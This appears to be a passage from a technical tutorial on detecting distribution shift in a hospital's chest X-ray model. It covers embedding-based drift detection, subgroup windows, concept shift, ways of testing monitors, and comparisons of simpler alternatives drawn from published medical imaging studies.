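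The researchers explain the cause with a toy problem. Each case has two features that usually lie within a few units of zero, and apart from occasional noise, the label depends only on whether the first feature is positive. The best classifier ignores the second feature, so it treats a case at (1, 1000) like any other positive case. If the second feature is a blood test, doctors would want to know about a value of 1,000. If it is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. No one can tell from the training labels which of these applies.

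Feature collapse can ruin detection without reducing accuracy much. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested whether distance-based methods, using networks trained on everyday photographs, could recognise pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. With an ordinary network, one method classified 93.6% of the familiar photographs correctly, but its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.498, no better than guessing. With a constrained network, its accuracy rose to 95.7% and its AUROC to 0.959. A second method's AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.958.

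The constraint keeps the distance between two embeddings roughly in proportion to the distance between the inputs:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

Here f is the encoder, x and x′ are any two inputs, and a and b are positive constants. The lower limit prevents collapse by ensuring that different inputs have different embeddings. The x + y encoder violates this limit because (3, 1) and (1, 3) are about 2.8 apart but both have the embedding 4. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from changing the embedding a lot.

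The constrained and ordinary networks also had different designs, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. The 2020 paper enforced its version of the constraint with a training penalty, and it calls its explanation of why the penalty works speculative. The 2026 tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* still lists feature collapse as a risk for this kind of network and a training penalty as the way to prevent it.

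A hospital that buys a finished model can't retrain it, but may be able to use embeddings from several of the model's layers. This may help because an earlier layer detected pacemakers much better than the last hidden layer in an experiment by Anthony and Kamnitsas.

The other remedy is a second encoder, which helps only if it keeps what the first one discards. An encoder that outputs x − y turns (3, 1) and (1, 3) into 2 and −2, which reveals the change, but one that outputs 2x + 2y gives 8 for both and misses it. Two encoders trained on similar images for similar tasks may well discard the same features, so our hospital should pair its self-supervised encoder with a very different one, such as an autoencoder.

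It should also check the steps after the encoder, because reducing an embedding to 64 principal components, as Badea and colleagues did, can discard a change that the encoder kept.

Some changes are best measured without an encoder. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that distance-based detectors struggle to detect subtle differences in how machines acquire images, even when those differences harm the model's performance. Networks learn to ignore such differences, so clustering their embeddings can miss them too. Our hospital could measure the noise and sharpness of each X-ray and chart the daily averages.

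### A new disease resembles a known one

Patterns of chemical marks on a tumour's DNA, called methylation, help doctors identify the type of tumour. A classifier trained on a fixed list of types may assign one of them with high confidence even when the patient's tumour type isn't on the list.

Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, trained one network on 65 classes of sarcoma (cancers of bone and soft tissue) and another on 91 classes of brain tumour. They tested, without clustering, whether each network's embeddings could reveal tumours from the other collection. They counted the six tumour types that appeared in both collections as familiar. Their best method represented each known class by a single direction in the embedding space and gave a high score to any sample that didn't line up with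 any of them.

With sarcomas as the familiar tumours, the method's AUROC was 0.976, and a threshold that caught 95% of the brain tumours wrongly flagged about 7% of the sarcomas. With brain tumours as the familiar ones, the AUROC was 0.957 and the false-flag rate was about 13%. Distance to the nearest neighbours did almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.974 and 0.951. (The results for Mahalanobis distance are unclear, because the paper gives its AUROC in the sarcoma test as 0.61 in the text and 0.91 in a table.)

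Telling a sarcoma from a brain tumour is fairly easy, so the researchers also tested 33 samples from real patients. The training data did not include these tumour types, and a classifier in clinical use had failed to identify the samples correctly. The classifier the researchers examined was more than 90% confident about 14 of the 33. The detector gave most of them high scores, with a median of about 0.82, compared with 0.31 for the sarcomas in the training set.

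The samples that the detector accepted as familiar came from tumours closely related to known ones and driven by similar genetic abnormalities. New diseases like these are the hardest for any novelty score to detect, because the score measures resemblance to known cases. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also flag more tumours of known types.

For flagged samples, Alom and colleagues suggest a specialist pathology review or a different molecular test, such as sequencing the tumour's genes. The look-alikes that the detector misses would never reach this second check. A laboratory could instead list the known tumour types that have close relatives and order the second test whenever the classifier reports one of them.

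In our hospital, a new virus might cause pneumonia that looks just like ordinary pneumonia on an X-ray. The monitor wouldn't flag the images, but the model would mark more patients as positive, so a chart of its outputs should show that pneumonia seems more common. Doctors would still need laboratory tests to discover the virus. If the new disease replaced ordinary pneumonia case for case, the outputs wouldn't change either.

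### What the Ontario study detected

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) tested monitoring on a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between 2016 and 2020, and a classifier for 14 findings. Its main detector combined a 512-number autoencoder embedding with the classifier's 14 probabilities, then compared batches of images using MMD rather than clustering.

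For the COVID-19 test, they repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed steady as the first wave arrived. The detector picked up the start of the wave and later its end, but with a delay. Radiologists could see the change plainly. Haze in both lungs, previously uncommon, had become frequent, and fewer people were coming to hospital with other illnesses.

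The classifier may have become less safe for some patients even though its AUROC held steady. If the AUROC for one finding fell by 0.14 and the other 13 held, the average would fall by only 0.01. When the team changed the mix of hospital sites in another experiment, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, but the scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

An average over patients can hide harm in the same way. Suppose our pneumonia model detects 81% of cases in adults and 60% in children, and children account for 5% of cases. If its sensitivity in children halves to 30%, overall sensitivity falls from about 80% to 78.5%, which the hospital would probably attribute to chance. Monitoring the model's outputs may also miss the problem. Badea and colleagues warn that a model's probabilities can stay nearly stable under a change that later causes failures in a subgroup.

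Kore and colleagues also created artificial shifts by replacing part of a batch of 4,000 images with images from a single group of patients. The combined method detected the shift when images from patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the batch, but for patients over 65 it detected the shift only when 30% was replaced.

This may be partly because young patients were rarer. They made up 6% of all patients, so replacing 5% of the batch raised their share to nearly 11%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, and replacing 30% of the batch raised their share only to about 73%. But the detector was better at detecting extra inpatients (57% of patients) than extra outpatients (19%). The researchers could not explain the pattern, and they warn that a detector may protect some groups better than others.

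When the hospital records a characteristic such as age, counting patients can detect smaller shifts than comparing images. With two batches of 4,000, replacing 10% of one with patients over 65 would raise that group's share from 62% to about 66%, a difference of about 3.5 standard deviations. A count could therefore detect this shift, which is one-third the size of the one the image detector needed.

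Batch size also made a large difference. When the researchers increased the share of men by replacing images, the p-value never fell below 0.1 in batches of 500, even when they replaced half the batch. In batches of 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40% of the batch with images of men. Our hospital would need 20 days to collect 4,000 images.

Koch and colleagues had similar difficulty with photographs of the retina, from which people cannot tell a patient's sex. Only their classifier-based test detected a change in the proportion of male and female patients, and it needed 30,000 training images to do so 79% of the time. Missing this shift would probably have done little harm, because the eye-disease model's sensitivity was 66% for both sexes.

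### A small group disappears in the average

Suppose a window contains n images, a share w of them belongs to one group, and a new protocol moves that group's embeddings by d standard deviations in one direction. The average of the whole window moves by only w × d. Dividing the movement by the random variation in each average gives the strength of the signal:

Whole window: d × w × √n

Window containing only the group: d × √(wn)

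The second signal is stronger by a factor of 1/√w. Children make up 1% of our hospital's images, so a window containing only their images is ten times as sensitive to a change that affects only them. If the protocol moves their embeddings by two standard deviations, five days of images from the whole hospital give a signal of about 0.6, which is indistinguishable from noise. The images from the ten children seen in those five days give a signal of 6.3.

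Dilution can also hide a shift in which small groups disappear. About 70% of the patients in Koch and colleagues' data were Latin American. When a new batch contained only Latin American patients, it resembled the reference set so closely that two of the three detection methods missed the change, and the third needed 2,000 training images to detect it almost perfectly. Batches containing only White, African or Asian patients were easier to detect.

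A hospital can create a separate window only for a group it knows about. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) examines groups that the usual labels don't distinguish. One model in the study detected pneumothorax (air around the lung) in a public collection of chest X-rays, with an overall AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the cases it had missed and noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

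The team then labelled the drains and found that the model's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had apparently learned to recognise the treatment, so it performed worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. If a hospital moved such a model from its wards to its emergency department, a much larger share of cases would be untreated, and the model could miss many of them even if pneumothorax was no more common than before.

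The researchers also tested whether clustering could find these hidden groups. They took all the test images with a given label, ran k-means on the model's embeddings with two to five clusters, and looked for a pair of clusters with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A person comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference.

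The same method failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The model there was much better at recognising abnormal images with metal implants (AUROC 0.98) than those with degenerative joint disease (0.76). But implants appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and joint disease in 12% and 8%. So clusters can suggest groups to investigate but won't reliably reveal every group that matters. The method also required labels to identify which predictions were wrong.

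Our hospital can start with groups it already records, such as children, intensive care patients and each machine's patients, and then add its clusters as further windows. When records lack the details needed to define a group, it could also try newer methods for finding hidden groups, such as the one in *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which is meant for medical images.

Each extra window adds false alarms, however, so the hospital should choose a few groups where a failure would do the most harm.

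### The baseline follows a slow change

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of monitoring methods, distinguishes two kinds of slow change. In incremental drift, the data changes smoothly, as when an X-ray detector wears out. In gradual drift, old and new kinds of data arrive together in changing proportions, as when a hospital replaces its machines one ward at a time.

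A baseline that keeps updating can hide either kind. Suppose our hospital compares each day's average embedding with the average of the previous 30 days, and a worn detector moves the images by 0.002 standard deviations a day. The images in the baseline are on average 15.5 days old, so the gap between them and today's images stays at about 0.031 standard deviations. That is less than half the normal daily variation in an average over 200 images, which is about 0.071, so even a CUSUM chart with the usual allowance of 0.5 would tend to miss it.

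After a year, the same images would be 0.73 standard deviations from a fixed baseline, or about ten times the normal daily variation. The difference would exceed three times that variation after about 15 weeks.

The COVID-19 test by Kore and colleagues used a moving baseline: it compared two 30-day periods that advanced together. This suited a sudden event. But once both periods fell inside a long wave, they would look alike, and the detector could stop reporting a shift while patients were still very different from those before the pandemic.

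A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) found this with 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. Ordinary changes in borrowers accumulated until the combined severity score reached its maximum in the later periods. The score could then no longer distinguish an added artificial shift from the background, although the raw distances used to calculate it still could.

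Our hospital should therefore keep its original reference set and compare each month's images with those from the same season in that set. It can use a more recent baseline for daily alarms if it needs one. It should also plot the raw distance from the original set, because an alarm that has been on for a year doesn't show whether the images are still changing.

### The inputs stay the same but their meaning changes

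A pure concept shift leaves P(X) unchanged, so no monitor that uses only the inputs can detect it. Suppose a monitor calculates a number T from recent inputs and stored reference data, and raises an alarm when T exceeds a threshold h. The inputs are drawn from P(X), so if P(X) hasn't changed, the probability of an alarm, P(T > h), hasn't changed either. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate will still raise an alarm 1% of the time after a pure concept shift.

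*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that, without labels, a monitor can detect a change in what the inputs mean only if the inputs change too. This limit applies equally to a second encoder, an earlier layer, a larger window or a separate window for each subgroup. It also applies to the model's own outputs, because a fixed model calculates them from the inputs. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), monitors that don't use labels rely on the assumption that the inputs and their meaning often change together.

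Solozobov checked this with the loan data. When he changed which borrowers had defaulted and nothing else about their loans, none of his four monitors changed at all in any period. That result was certain in advance because the monitors received identical inputs. In two other tests, he altered the borrowers' details in the same way but changed the outcomes in only one. The monitors responded to the altered details, but their readings could not show which test included the changed outcomes.

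Medicine has produced similar shifts when treatment improved. A model built on New York patients from March 2020 predicted who would die of COVID-19 in hospital. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability* found that it greatly overestimated the risk in the second wave, both in New York and in the Netherlands. The researchers think this was partly because doctors had learned how to treat the disease, so the same measurements on admission now meant a better chance of survival. (The mix of patients had probably changed too, so this was not a pure concept shift.)

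When treatment changes, a hospital has to compare its model's predictions with patient outcomes to learn whether the model still works. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* covers 76,588 UK patients in the second wave, when doctors routinely gave corticosteroids. The predicted risks matched the outcomes about as well as they had in the first wave, whereas the New York model had failed after a change in treatment.

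Sometimes the inputs change too, but misleadingly. In *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics*, a model's average predicted risk of death for patients in Barcelona rose from 18.1% in the first wave to 23.5% in the third, while the actual death rate stayed near 20%. An output monitor could have detected the rise, but staff might have concluded that the patients were sicker. The AUROC did not differ significantly between waves, so it would not have shown that the predictions had become too high.

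A hospital can detect these shifts by labeling a sample of recent cases. Suppose our hospital's doctors adopt a definition of pneumonia so strict that half the former cases no longer count. The model normally marks about 27 patients a day, of whom eight have pneumonia, so over four days the hospital would expect about 32 true cases among 108 marked patients. Under the new definition it would find about 16, a fall of more than three standard deviations. The staff who label the sample need to use the new definition, or they will miss the shift.

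Labelling only the marked patients can't show how many cases the model misses. The hospital also needs to label a random sample of the unmarked patients, which is much less efficient. Before the definition changed, about two of the 173 unmarked patients each day had pneumonia, so a sample of 300 would contain only three or four missed cases.

The sample should include images that the monitor doesn't flag, because a concept shift can affect images that look ordinary. It should also be updated as the mix of patients changes. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital that labels 90 men and 10 women every month. Suppose its model is right for 95% of men and 80% of women. Overall accuracy in the sample is then 93.5%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true figure is 81.5%, but the hospital will keep reporting 93.5% until it changes how it samples.

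Labels can mislead even when the sample is right. *Validation is not enough* describes how a model's warning of deterioration may prompt earlier treatment, which changes the outcome the hospital later uses to judge the warning. If the patient recovers because of the treatment, the warning looks like a mistake. The hospital should record whether clinicians saw the model's prediction before they acted. It can also ask a radiologist who hasn't seen the X-ray model's prediction to read the original image, since later treatment can't change what that image shows.

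## Test the monitor against known shifts and simpler methods

Before staff rely on the monitor, our hospital can test it on known changes. The hospital has 13 test weeks that were not used to fit the clusters or set the thresholds. It also has about 730 images from the old bedside unit on which the pneumonia model caught only half the cases, and these can serve as an example of a harmful shift. Koch and colleagues recommend testing detectors before live use on historical data from real shifts in a deployed model's data.

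### Replay ordinary weeks first

In the first run, the hospital leaves the test weeks unaltered, joins them end to end, feeds them to the monitor one day at a time, and counts the alarms. If the thresholds are set to allow five false alarms a year, it should expect one or two in 91 days. Getting none proves little, because there is about a 29% chance of that even when the thresholds work as planned. The chance of four or more is only about 4%, so if that happens, the hospital should check its equipment log for a real change and, if it finds none, suspect the thresholds.

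This replay makes the monitor look slightly better than it is, because the weeks used to set the threshold come from the same year as the test weeks and include the same winter. Replaying a few months from the previous year would test the monitor on a flu season that wasn't used to set the threshold.

### Insert changes at known rates

To test detection, the hospital needs images that are new to the monitor:

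1. Choose a machine and remove its images from the fitting and threshold weeks. Rebuild the PCA, clusters and thresholds without them.
2. Pick a random start day in the test weeks.
3. From that day on, replace a fixed share of the daily images with images from the chosen machine.
4. Record how many days pass before the first alarm.
5. Repeat 200 times for each share, with different start days and images.

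The hospital can test the monitor with images from the old bedside unit without rebuilding the reference set, because it already left that unit out. Shares of 1%, 5% and 20% would mean 2, 10 and 40 images a day, and the last matches the new X-ray machine's share. The old unit's images should replace other bedside images. Otherwise the monitor may react to a larger share of very ill patients instead of the change in machine.

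Roschewitz and colleagues also repeated each test 200 times, which is enough to measure a detection rate of 80% to within about six percentage points. But all 200 runs draw on images from the same machine, so they don't measure how well the monitor would work on a different one. Holding out each machine in turn gives a better estimate of that.

The same steps work for a site, an age group or a disease. The hospital could remove the images of every child, or of every patient with tuberculosis, and add them back on a known date. The images would then be new to the monitor, but the vendor's model may have been trained on many like them. The hospital would need labels to tell whether the model does worse on them.

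Altering images with software is easier, but it poorly predicts how much a real shift will reduce a model's performance. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared ordinary alterations with generated X-rays that show how the same patient might look on another scanner or as the other sex. Performance drops on the generated images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real drops, compared with 0.30 for changes in sharpness, the best of the ordinary alterations. Adding contrast to some old images is still a reasonable way to check that the monitor works at all.

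Some of the inserted changes should be harmless. For example, if labels show that the model works equally well on two of the hospital's machines, the hospital can hold out one machine's data and then insert it to simulate a harmless equipment change. The hospital should also test every method and window size with nothing inserted. When Roschewitz and colleagues did this, most of their tests raised false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. The output test on mammograms raised them more often, because small random samples from very unequal classes can differ by chance.

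### Report delays, patients and harm

Every method in a comparison must have the same false-alarm rate, since any monitor can detect more by raising more alarms. Suppose our hospital sets the rate at five a year, inserts 40 images a day, and gets these results:

| Change inserted | Model's sensitivity | Runs with an alarm within 14 days | Median delay | Changed images before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
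| Old bedside unit | Falls from 80% to 50% | 90% | 4 days | 160 |
| A machine on which the model works well | Stays at 80% | 85% | 5 days | 200 |
| Nothing | Stays at 80% | 17% | – | – |

The last row is there because, at five false alarms a year, about 17% of 14-day periods contain at least one by chance. In the first row, about eight of the 160 images show pneumonia, and the model would miss two or three more of those eight than usual before the alarm.

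In the first two rows, the monitor reacts almost equally to a machine that harms patients and one that doesn't, so an alarm wouldn't help staff tell them apart. Reporting only an average detection rate would hide this problem. It would also hide the fact that a monitor catches every new scanner but no change in disease.

The average detection delay can also mislead if the hospital leaves out the runs in which the monitor missed the shift. A monitor that detects the shift after two days in half the runs and never detects it in the others would then have an average delay of two days. The hospital can account for the misses by using the median delay over all runs and counting each miss as a delay longer than the test.

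### Why a high AUROC can say little

Many papers on detecting unfamiliar images report only an AUROC. Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, points out that this kind of test measures how well a detector separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, regardless of how well the model performs on them, and that the unfamiliar images often have nothing to do with the task.

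In the retinal study by Koch and colleagues, how easily a shift was detected depended heavily on the choice of images. All three methods detected the shift perfectly when the new photographs were too poor to interpret. The classifier that learns to tell old images from new needed only 100 training images and 50 test images from each group to do this, but it needed 30,000 training images to detect most changes in the sex distribution of patients.

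A test set can also mix easy and hard cases. Suppose 90% of the unfamiliar images are hand X-rays, which the monitor ranks perfectly, and the other 10% are chest X-rays from a new machine, which it can't distinguish from familiar images at all. The monitor's overall AUROC would still be 0.95.

Even without such a mixture, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 can miss many unfamiliar images at the threshold a hospital would use. If the scores for ordinary and unfamiliar images are both bell-shaped and equally spread, a cut-off that flags 1% of ordinary images flags about half of the unfamiliar ones. With an AUROC of 0.80, it flags about 13% of them.

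Good results on everyday photographs may not carry over to medical images. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a comparison in which Mahalanobis distance did far worse on chest X-rays than on everyday photographs. This was probably because the X-ray classes overlapped more.

### Compare clusters with simpler methods

Our hospital should run the same tests on at least a few rivals, which differ a lot in what they need:

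| Method | Detects best | Needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Unusual images and changes in the mix of familiar ones | Reference embeddings | Harmless changes also raise alarms |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Unusual images | All the reference embeddings, kept in storage | Misses changes in the mix |
| Classifier that tells old from new | Almost any consistent difference | Hundreds or thousands of recent images | Needs retraining for each new window |
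| Changes in model outputs | Changes in how common a disease is | The model's probabilities | Misses many scanner changes |
| Label-free performance estimates | Errors that come with lower confidence | Probabilities and a labelled validation set | Unreliable when prevalence changes |
| Disagreement among models | Individual predictions that may be wrong | Usually several models trained on labelled cases | Expensive, and the models can share mistakes |

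### Nearest-neighbour distance

This method scores a new case by its distance to its k-th closest reference case, so you don't have to choose a number of clusters or assume a shape for them. Woodland and colleagues compared it with Mahalanobis distance and output confidence for finding scans on which a network had outlined the liver badly. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each distance.

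| Network | Test scans | Badly outlined | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MRI | 27 | 14 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Second MRI | 352 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Third MRI | 352 | 349 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| CT | 248 | 22 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Nearest-neighbour distance did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance on MRI but not on CT. Output confidence was the best method in some cases and worse than guessing in others. The evidence for these differences is thin because the third network had only three well-outlined scans to compare with the rest, and the team chose the settings that did best on the test scans.

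Nearest neighbours had a clearer advantage on the raw features, before dimensionality reduction. For the first MRI network, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.48 for Mahalanobis distance, and each scan took about 0.02 seconds.

The best k was always 256, the largest value the team tried. The first MRI network was trained on only 337 scans, so its score measured how far a scan lay from most of the training set rather than from a few close matches. This is fairly similar to measuring the distance to a single centre.

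Our hospital's 25,000 reference embeddings, of 32 numbers each, take up only a few megabytes, and comparing 200 images a day with all of them takes very little computation.

### A classifier that tells old from new

In the retinal study, this classifier beat MMD on low-resolution images, and it detected drops in image quality more often at full resolution. At full resolution, with the same 1,000 training images from each group, it detected the shift to the lowest acceptable quality 47% of the time from 50 test images, 81% from 100 and 96% from 200. These results depended heavily on the network, as a shallow one with four layers detected the same shift only 18% of the time, even with 500 test images.

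Our new machine would take four weeks to produce 1,100 images, enough to train the classifier and leave 100 for testing. Roschewitz and colleagues left the method out of their own comparison partly because training a classifier for every new batch is impractical in continuous monitoring. The method makes more sense as a weekly or monthly check, particularly with a simple classifier that uses stored embeddings instead of images.

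### Changes in outputs

Output tests don't need recent images for training, and in the retinal study one of them matched the classifier at detecting patients with other eye diseases but did worse on most other shifts. In chest X-rays, Roschewitz and colleagues found that tests on outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the sex ratio. Tests on embeddings did better on those changes but worse on changes in prevalence, of which they detected fewer than half, even with 1,000 images.

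A hospital group should monitor each site's outputs separately. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated a system that serves several hospitals and gave each hospital its own monitor. The separate monitors had an F1 score, which balances missed shifts against false alarms, 1.4% to 10.3% higher than a single monitor on the pooled predictions.

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of input and output monitoring. Guan and Zhou tested PathGen-CLIP, a model that compares a small microscope image with a written description of tumour tissue and one of normal tissue, then converts the similarities into probabilities. Three hospitals that used the same scanner supplied 33,560 reference images. Two other hospitals, each with a different scanner,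 supplied 34,904 and 85,054 images. Half the images in each group showed tumour.

The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of the two new hospitals. They measured each batch's distance from the reference set and divided it by the typical distance of a batch drawn from the reference set itself. They also calculated the model's average confidence, which is 0 if every probability is 0.5 and 1 if every probability is 0 or 1:

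C = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

| Measure | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | About 25 times normal | About 25 times normal |
| Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times normal | About 270 times normal |
| Change in confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

Every input test, including a simple classifier trained to tell the new images from the reference ones, detected both shifts. But the model performed much worse at one hospital and slightly better at the other, and the hospital where it improved had the larger Mahalanobis distance. Only the model's confidence moved in the same direction as its performance. This fits Badea and colleagues' finding that output signals were better than embedding signals at predicting a worse Brier score.

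The 40 batches make the result look stronger than it is, because they all come from two hospitals and the 20 from hospital 4 reuse each of its images about three times on average. A signal unrelated to performance would have had a one-in-four chance of moving in the right direction at both hospitals.

Confidence may also work less well when disease is rare. Suppose ten of our 200 daily patients have pneumonia and the model usually gives them a probability of 0.8. If a new machine lowers that to 0.5, C falls by 0.03. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the model misses all ten patients, yet C rises by 0.01 because the model is wrong but more confident than before.

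### Label-free performance estimates

Some methods try to estimate accuracy without labels. On an ordinary day, our model marks 27 of 200 patients. If their average predicted probability of pneumonia is 0.30 and the model is well calibrated, about eight of them have it. If the average for the 173 unmarked patients is 0.012, about two of them have it too. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 8 out of 10, or 80%.

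Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested this method and several others on three public chest X-ray collections and three findings. Their best method uses labelled validation images to set a confidence cut-off, rather than assuming the probabilities are accurate. It chooses the cut-off so that the share of marked validation images above it equals the model's known positive predictive value. The share of new marked images above that cut-off is the estimated positive predictive value on the new data. The method does the same for the unmarked images.

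The methods' accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on new images from the collection used for training, and by about five points on the other two collections.

The team then added white bars to the sides of X-rays, mostly those of patients with fluid around the lungs, so that a model trained on the images learned to rely on the bars. As the bars became a less reliable sign of fluid in the test images, the estimates followed the decline in performance but were too optimistic. When the researchers instead varied the share of patients with fluid from 5% to 95%, every method performed poorly.

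Our hospital would have the same trouble in an outbreak. Suppose the model gives an average probability of 0.45 to the patients it flags correctly and 0.24 to those it flags wrongly. On an ordinary day, with eight correct flags and 19 wrong ones, the estimated positive predictive value is 30%, which is correct. In an outbreak, with 24 correct flags and 17 wrong ones, the estimate is 36%, but the true value is 59%.

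Flühmann and colleagues therefore recommend running a shift detector alongside the estimates. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) offers another estimator for tables of patient data instead of images, but it also assumes covariate shift.

### Disagreement among models

A hospital can also compare its deployed model's output with that of other models. In the Stanford study *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five networks to detect bleeding in the brain and compared their outputs with those of an FDA-cleared product. Like our hospital, the researchers could see only the product's output. They tested the system on 2,919 CT studies, 45% of which showed bleeding.

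| Five networks | Product was right | Product was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

When all five agreed with the product, it was wrong 8.5% of the time, compared with 35% when at least one disagreed. But all five also agreed with 138 of its 592 mistakes, mostly involving very faint bleeds or features that looked just like bleeding. For those patients, the monitor would have falsely reassured radiologists.

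The value of the flags depended on how common bleeding was. At a prevalence of 30%, reviewing the least trusted negative results raised accuracy by 3.4%, at the cost of needless reviews in 1.1% of cases. At 5%, the gain was 0.41% and the cost 1.4%. These figures assume that radiologists always get the reviewed cases right. (Bleeding appeared in about 35% of Stanford's scans of in-patients but only 6.5% of those from its emergency department, which is hard to square with the Stanford Medicine article that placed this benefit in emergency departments.)

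The five networks learned from 18,370 labelled studies, and the benefit of more data levelled off after about 10,000. Few hospitals have that many labelled studies for each product they use. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over time to detect shifts, but they didn't test this.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) measure disagreement within a single network in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They train the network's last layer to produce many plausible versions of each prediction, then find the version that disagrees most often with the usual predictions on a batch of cases. The method raises an alarm if this disagreement rate is higher than in nearly all ordinary batches. It is designed to ignore harmless shifts, and they report few false alarms from such shifts, including in hospital records. The model must be trained this way from the start,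 so our hospital can't apply the method to a finished product.

Detectron, an earlier method, trains a second classifier to match the model's predictions on old data and contradict them on new data. The two can disagree even when a shift is harmless, which raises a false alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) gives an example in which all the new cases have shifted but the model still classifies them correctly. A second classifier can still match the model on every old case and contradict it on many new ones.

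### Whether clusters add anything

None of these studies of the retina, liver, brain or tumour tissue tested clustering. In the few direct comparisons on medical data, clustering was no more accurate than the alternatives. The k-means detector in the smartwatch study did worse than a nearest-neighbour method, which could also use each patient's earlier sessions. On brain MRI, the mixture of clusters was slightly less accurate than a full store of normal patches. The mixture was faster, but speed matters little with only 200 embeddings a day.

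No published study appears to have shown clustering detect a medical shift that a simpler method missed. Its most plausible advantage is that cluster occupancy can show staff which kind of image has become more common, whereas an old-versus-new classifier or MMD mainly shows that something has changed. Nobody seems to have tested whether this information helps staff find the cause sooner.

Our hospital can test both claims with the runs it has already prepared. For single images, it should compare the eight clusters with one cluster and with nearest-neighbour distance. For whole windows, it should compare occupancy with MMD and with a chart of the vendor's probabilities. It should test every method on the same inserted changes at the same false-alarm rate. Staff could then try to identify the cause of 20 alarms, ten with the cluster counts and ten without. If the clusters don't lead to earlier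 alarms or quicker explanations, the hospital can drop them and keep the simpler methods, which have fewer thresholds to maintain.

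## Respond to an alarm and update the reference

Suppose the monitor has passed its tests, and one Tuesday the seven-day occupancy chart raises an alarm because bedside images have risen from 30% to 40% of the total. Staff should make the quick checks first:

1. Confirm that every image is reaching the model and the monitor intact.
2. Look at typical images from the cluster that changed.
3. Check recorded details such as the ward, the machine and the patient's age.
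4. Label a sample of recent images and measure the model's performance.
5. Log the alarm, warn users, recalibrate the model, restrict it or suspend it.

If the first check reveals a fault in the monitor, staff can fix it and stop. Otherwise they need step 4, even if they have found the cause, because a shift with a known cause can still be harmful.

### Check the pipeline before the patients

The share of bedside images can rise even when their number doesn't. On a normal day, our hospital takes 60 bedside images and 140 others, so the bedside share is 30%. If a network fault stops 50 of the others from arriving, the bedside share rises to 40%. Staff should therefore check the number of images in each cluster as well as the shares.

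The hospital can also send the same 20 stored images through the whole system every morning. Their embeddings and probabilities should match the previous day's within rounding error. If they don't, the software has changed, and the alarm may not reflect a change in the patients.

Pipeline faults are common enough to dominate one of the few published accounts of routine monitoring. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built itself and runs more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly run counts of two algorithms fell to zero. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, stopped because the description attached to the scans had changed and the routing software no longer recognised them. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped because a change in the clinic's technical systems had cut off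 its images. The team retired it because another model could do the job.

A monitor that only compares embeddings could miss both failures, because it would have no new embeddings to compare. Our hospital should therefore add an alarm for days with far too few images.

### Look at the images and their records

If all the images are arriving, a radiographer can look at 20 recent images from the bedside cluster mixed with 20 reference images from the same cluster, with the dates hidden. If the radiographer can't tell which are recent, the hospital may simply be receiving more bedside patients. If the recent ones stand out, the images themselves have changed. (A subtle change in noise could still escape notice.)

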